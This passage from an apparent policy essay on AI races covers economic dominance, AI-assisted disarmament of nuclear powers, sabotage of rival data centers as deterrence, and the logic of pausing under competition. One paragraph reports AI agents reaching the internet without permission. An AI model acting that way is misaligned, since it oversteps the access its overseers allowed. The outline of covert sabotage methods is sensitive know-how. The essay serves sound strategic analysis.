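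The spread of technology is a stronger objection. A follower can take apart a robot or train its own AI on the outputs of a better one. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are, so much of the new machinery would be in other countries. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would make the leader poorer for a while and conflict with values that many Americans hold. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still considers it plausible.

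One reader replied that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems did the research, since few people would know the secrets and human spies couldn't join an all-AI staff. The reader thought even a small country might then win with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument depends on the AI workforce keeping its employer's secrets. Developers can't yet assume it would, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in 2026.

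### Disarming a nuclear power

A country with nuclear weapons can resist a stronger one even if its economy is much smaller. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

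A leader could escape this limit only by removing its rival's ability to strike back. It could try to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses good enough to stop any weapons that remained. AI could plausibly help with each. It might find mobile launchers by searching satellite images faster than human analysts can. Cyberattacks on the command networks may be the most promising route.

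Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works through seawater, and they are so quiet that two occasionally collide. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed just one could lose its largest cities. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9% chance against each.

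An attacker also can't rehearse on the real target, and defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, nets over roads and faster mobile launchers. Even if an AI appeared to have located every weapon, a leader would have to trust it enough to launch hundreds of nuclear missiles. After 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

A two- or fourfold lead in general AI capability therefore seems far from decisive against a nuclear power. Winter-Levy's main worry is that AI could improve faster than a rival can adapt its forces, which may leave the rival vulnerable for a time, perhaps without knowing it. The rival could see sensors all over the seabed, but it would get no warning sign to respond to if a country only improved its software for analysing data it already collects.

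Nuclear weapons also do little against some of the routes described above. They can't deter a company that gains control of its own government through lobbying, or an AI that releases a disease whose origin nobody can trace.

### Sabotage as a check

Rivals could act before a leader is ready to use its advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the attempt could threaten the state's survival whether the rival succeeded or lost control of its AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers.

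A state could start by spying, then covertly damage training runs or corrupt a model's weights. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, destroy the building with missiles. Building data centers underground would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could still use hackers or insiders.

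If each side expects this, neither gains much by rushing for dominance. The threat also gives both sides a reason to accept inspections, so that a rival doesn't mistake an ordinary data center for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities and agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

The threat of sabotage may not work as well as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but better algorithms might produce a rapid gain in capability without changing how a data center looks from above. The saboteur also has limited time to respond, because it must notice the danger, agree on what it means and act before the leader can protect itself. If capability doubles every 4 months, and a spy agency and its government together need 8 months to respond, capability will have doubled twice by the time they act.

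Covert sabotage may also fail to deter a developer because the developer may not notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which would help to hide an attack. A developer who puts a poor result down to chance learns nothing about the risk of continuing. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to make its threat known, and that makes a wider conflict more likely. Still, a leader who can't rule out sabotage has less reason to expect that a few months' lead will last.

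### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can use its lead to be careful, stopping for about as long as the lead lasts before anyone passes it. In the earlier example, a warning sign comes 12 months before the leader reaches the dangerous level. If the leader stops just short of that level while its nearest rival, 3 months behind, carries on, society has 15 months to respond, one month less than the illustrative response in the first section takes. If all the American companies stop together, and the nearest remaining rival is a Chinese company 7 months behind, society has 19 months, which is enough.

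On these numbers, an agreement among American companies would gain more than twice as much time as one company could alone, even without any agreement from China. The real gain could be larger, because followers who learn by copying would have nothing new to copy. It could also be smaller if followers hired the leader's staff or used the pause to buy more chips. Either way, once a leader has used up its lead on one pause, that lead is no longer available for a later one.

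Fear of being overtaken works against this. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who think losing to a rival is unacceptable might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test.

The strength of the incentive depends on how likely the leader is to be overtaken. Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. A pause would cut this to 10%, but a rival that doesn't pause has an even chance of getting ahead, and its system would carry the full 20% risk. If the leader values its own success at 100, a rival's success at v and catastrophe at zero, then racing is worth 80 and pausing is worth

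0.5 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.8 × v = 45 + 0.4v

Pausing is better only if v is above 87.5, so a leader who thinks a rival's success would be 15% worse than its own will race. If the chance of being overtaken is only 10%, pausing is worth 81 + 0.08v, which is better than racing whatever the leader thinks of its rival. A leader with a secure lead therefore risks little by pausing, while to one with a narrow lead, pausing looks like conceding to the rival. Acceleration may make this worse, because a lead of the same size in capability amounts to fewer months.

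Leaders act on their own estimate of how far ahead they are. In May, an American official who believed DeepSeek's benchmarks would have put the US lead at two months, while one who believed CAISI's would have put it at eight. In July, news outlets reported in headlines that China had erased the gap. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress can discourage a pause that would have been safe, and an official who shares Johnson's worry that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge has little reason to check such a report closely. Independent measurements of foreign models are inexpensive and would help leaders judge their lead.

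The fear that a lead of a few months could be decisive can also do harm even if it is wrong, because each side needs only to suspect that it might be right, or that the other side believes it. Verified limits on both sides, as in Plan A, would directly reduce the chance of being overtaken, and so make a pause worthwhile even for leaders who trust their rivals very little.
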